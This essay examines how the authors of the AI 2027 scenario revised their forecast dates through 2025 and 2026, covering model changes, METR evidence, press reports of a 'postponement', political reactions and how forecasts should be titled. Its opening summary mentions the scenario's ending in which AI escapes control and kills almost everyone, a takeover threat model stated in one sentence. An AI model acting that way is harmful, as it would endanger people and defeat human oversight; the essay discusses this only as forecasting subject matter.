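The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is a good case for studying what forecasters lose when they name a year and then revise it, because the project has published and explained its changes of date since April 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody knows whether the original year will prove right.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and surpasses people at every intellectual task within about a year. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down just enough to keep its AI under control.

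In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland explained why the story is set in 2027. He and Kokotajlo began the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By the time they published, his median had moved later. They could easily adjust the scenario's figures for computing power, but moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely and because it "would be annoying to change".

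Alexander disclosed all this when he introduced the scenario in a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He added that he and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested that readers might think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things had roughly a one in five chance of going that fast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the project's other forecasters did.

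A careful reader could therefore find later dates in April 2025. Someone who saw only the title could not.

Lifland also thinks the story has too few drastic events. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely next step will never include one, even though a three-year period has a 67% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97³⁶).

### The dates

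The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' past median forecasts for AGI, meaning top-expert-dominating AI. The table combines these with dates from the group's other updates. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
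| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

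The group treats a forecast of "2028" with no month as mid-2028. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI shifted later by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

Both men had made much bigger changes before. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted early dates from people interested in AI safety because he assumed they were biased, as sceptics recommend. A year later he moved to 2050 because he had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. From 2021 to April 2025 he moved his median five times, always earlier. Forecasters who make full use of new evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, so a run like this suggests that he was reacting too slowly. The evidence is weak, though, because five moves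 in a row would all go the same way one time in sixteen even if both directions were equally likely.

### Changes of model and changes of evidence

A forecaster may change a date because something happened in the world or because they found a better way to interpret what was already known. Lifland had both reasons when he moved his date to 2033 in July 2025. METR had just reported that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and he had corrected errors in the original timelines model.

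The forecast was pushed back in December mainly because the model changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the scenario. With median settings, the old model predicted superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted them in 2032. The authors attribute most of the shift to better modeling of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding, and they say this changed their views more than new evidence did.

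This assumption can move a forecast date by years. Suppose six years of research at the normal pace remain before some milestone. If AI doubles the average pace, the research takes three years, and if AI raises it by only a fifth, the research takes five. A forecaster who switches from one assumption to the other moves the date by two years, even if nothing has happened.

With Lifland's settings, the new model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

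The move to earlier dates in April 2026 came mostly from evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, new AI models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and METR's revised test suite showed a faster trend than its old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a change that is harder to classify because it rests on how much a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months, which is a third of the year and a half by which his date moved.

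In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their methods more than their dates. They were unsure what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, so they added a forecast based on "coding uplift", the number of times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, doubles its excess over one every D months, and has to reach U, the wait is

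D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift, u, well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because of who had declined to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

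The forecasters also tried extrapolating revenue, and found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used each method only to estimate how much progress coding automation requires, then used the same model to calculate when AI would make that much progress.

New evidence prompted the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from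 July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it relies on rare runs of a model whose forecast had just failed.

The authors could not determine why the forecast had failed. One possibility is that they overcorrected in December 2025, when they lowered their assumption about how much AI speeds up research before full automation. If METR is right, the real speed-up was much larger than they expected.

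### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 against events up to 31 December and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One of its least accurate predictions was for coding uplift, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial with experienced developers, and assumed a speed-up for early 2025 that it later thought AI had reached only at the end of the year. The estimate was therefore already too high when the scenario was published. The project had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead seemed to be two months at most. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted.

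AI 2027 has AI automating coding in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 35, and coding automation arrives in March 2028. In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, and the same calculation then gives a date between May and December 2027. By November they thought that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison covers only one quantity, and others may still lag behind the scenario.

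### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo himself wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his usual estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, treated the delay as a public failure in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In Marcus's words, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

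Marcus was right that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI in 2027 and thought it slightly more likely than not that AGI would not arrive in the 2020s. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo had not conceded this, since his median of around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty", allowed for a much earlier arrival. The term runs until January 2029, so Marcus's forecast is also unresolved.

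Newspapers covered the story in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. A reader who took 2027 and 2034 as the old and new dates for the same event would infer a seven-year delay, nearly three times as long as the change in Kokotajlo's median for AGI. Qubit's Hungarian headline was *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), or "AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed".

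The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with the output of a new model at median settings, and had presented the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's when they used Lifland's settings. The group admitted that the comparison was an easy mistake to make, since it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It wrote to each publication, but said in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that only one had replied, and that it denied any error.

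The Guardian's article, as summarized in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected a longer wait, but the headline still announced a delay.

### What officials did

The scenario had reached the White House long before anyone revised it, but it may not have had the effect its writers wanted. Antena 3 reports that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, when he discussed the AI arms race with China. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes him as saying, when asked about pausing AI development, that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The response concludes that the scenario completely failed to make him take a pause seriously, and that only readers already committed to AI safety would see safety as its main point.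 A story about two countries racing for superintelligence can easily make an official more determined to win.

Marcus makes the much broader claim that the United States had built its national policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around the belief that AGI was imminent. His evidence is that the White House follows podcasts on which the scenario was received favorably, and that the scenario's talking points had turned up in Washington. This may show that the scenario influenced how officials talked, but not which decisions they would have made differently if the title had named another year.

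Any harm from the revision itself would be easier to spot, because it would have to come after November 2025. One decision that fits the timing is a December 2025 executive order that limited state regulation of AI. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* describes Krishnan as instrumental in crafting it. Someone who felt misled about the danger might well have pushed harder for such an order. But Krishnan had come to the White House from the technology industry and a venture capital firm, so he had other likely reasons to oppose state rules, and Vance had been unenthusiastic about a pause before the 2027 date was revised. The timing alone is weak evidence that the revision influenced the order. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026 and, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), gave no reason.

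The revision also did not end official interest in the authors. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo, the lead author of the supposedly discredited forecast, testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, ten months after Marcus's announcement. More officials might have listened if there had been no "postponement".

### The critics after November 2026

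When the dates moved earlier again, the authors faced a different complaint. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but argued that people making large updates should have made many of them months before. He asked whether they had needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR reported. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

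Naam, by contrast, thinks the group's latest dates still rest on charts that overstate what AI can do in real work. Marcus had criticized the group for naming too early a date, Mowshowitz thought many people had been slow to bring their dates forward, and Naam thinks they should not have brought them forward. The group could not have protected its reputation by choosing a date that nobody would attack.

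### Would leading with the median have helped?

Marcus and the newspapers reacted to the revision as villagers react to a false alarm, although 2027 had not yet begun. Honest updating therefore does forecasters more harm than the crying-wolf arithmetic suggests, because they can lose trust over a date that may still prove right. That risk also gives them a reason to revise quietly or not at all. Keeping 2027 as the headline after the authors had stopped believing it would have been worse, since readers would have had a false account of the authors' beliefs as well as an uncertain forecast.

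If the title had used the lead author's median, it would have been *AI 2028*. By November 2025 that median was around 2030, and Marcus could have written almost the same article. Putting the medians beside the title would mainly have helped in January, by giving journalists an accurate earlier date to compare with the new ones. "Expert delays forecast by two and a half years" is still an embarrassing headline, but it is true. Adding the medians would also have taken only a sentence, whereas resetting the whole story would have taken months.

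A title can't be revised when the forecast changes. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and Lifland began writing, 2028 when they published and 2030 seven months later, so any single year would have been out of date at some point. A title with no year would have avoided this, but it might have attracted fewer readers, and Lifland says the team wanted a wide audience. Nobody can tell how much of the attention came from the year rather than the story. The group seems to think a year is worth including, since it called its next scenario, published in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

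Readers would have learned more from the range of dates than from the mode or the median. In December 2025, just before the newspapers reported the delay, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A ministry with nine-to-one costs plans around the 10% date, so its target was still 2027, even on the forecast of the more cautious of the two main authors. If officials relaxed because they had read that the danger was postponed, and the authors' current dates are right, those officials lost a year of preparation. Lifland had published these figures, but newspapers left them out of their headlines, so a forecaster who wants officials to use the early date probably has to say "plan for 2027" explicitly.

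The authors may soon be blamed for a second false alarm. The title of their November 2026 update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This time the year matches their medians for the superhuman AI researcher, so they can't be accused of putting a modal year in the title. But the text is less certain than the title, and its dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which the authors are calling for. If development is slowed and 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, their forecast will not have been tested, but anyone who remembers only the title will count it as wrong.
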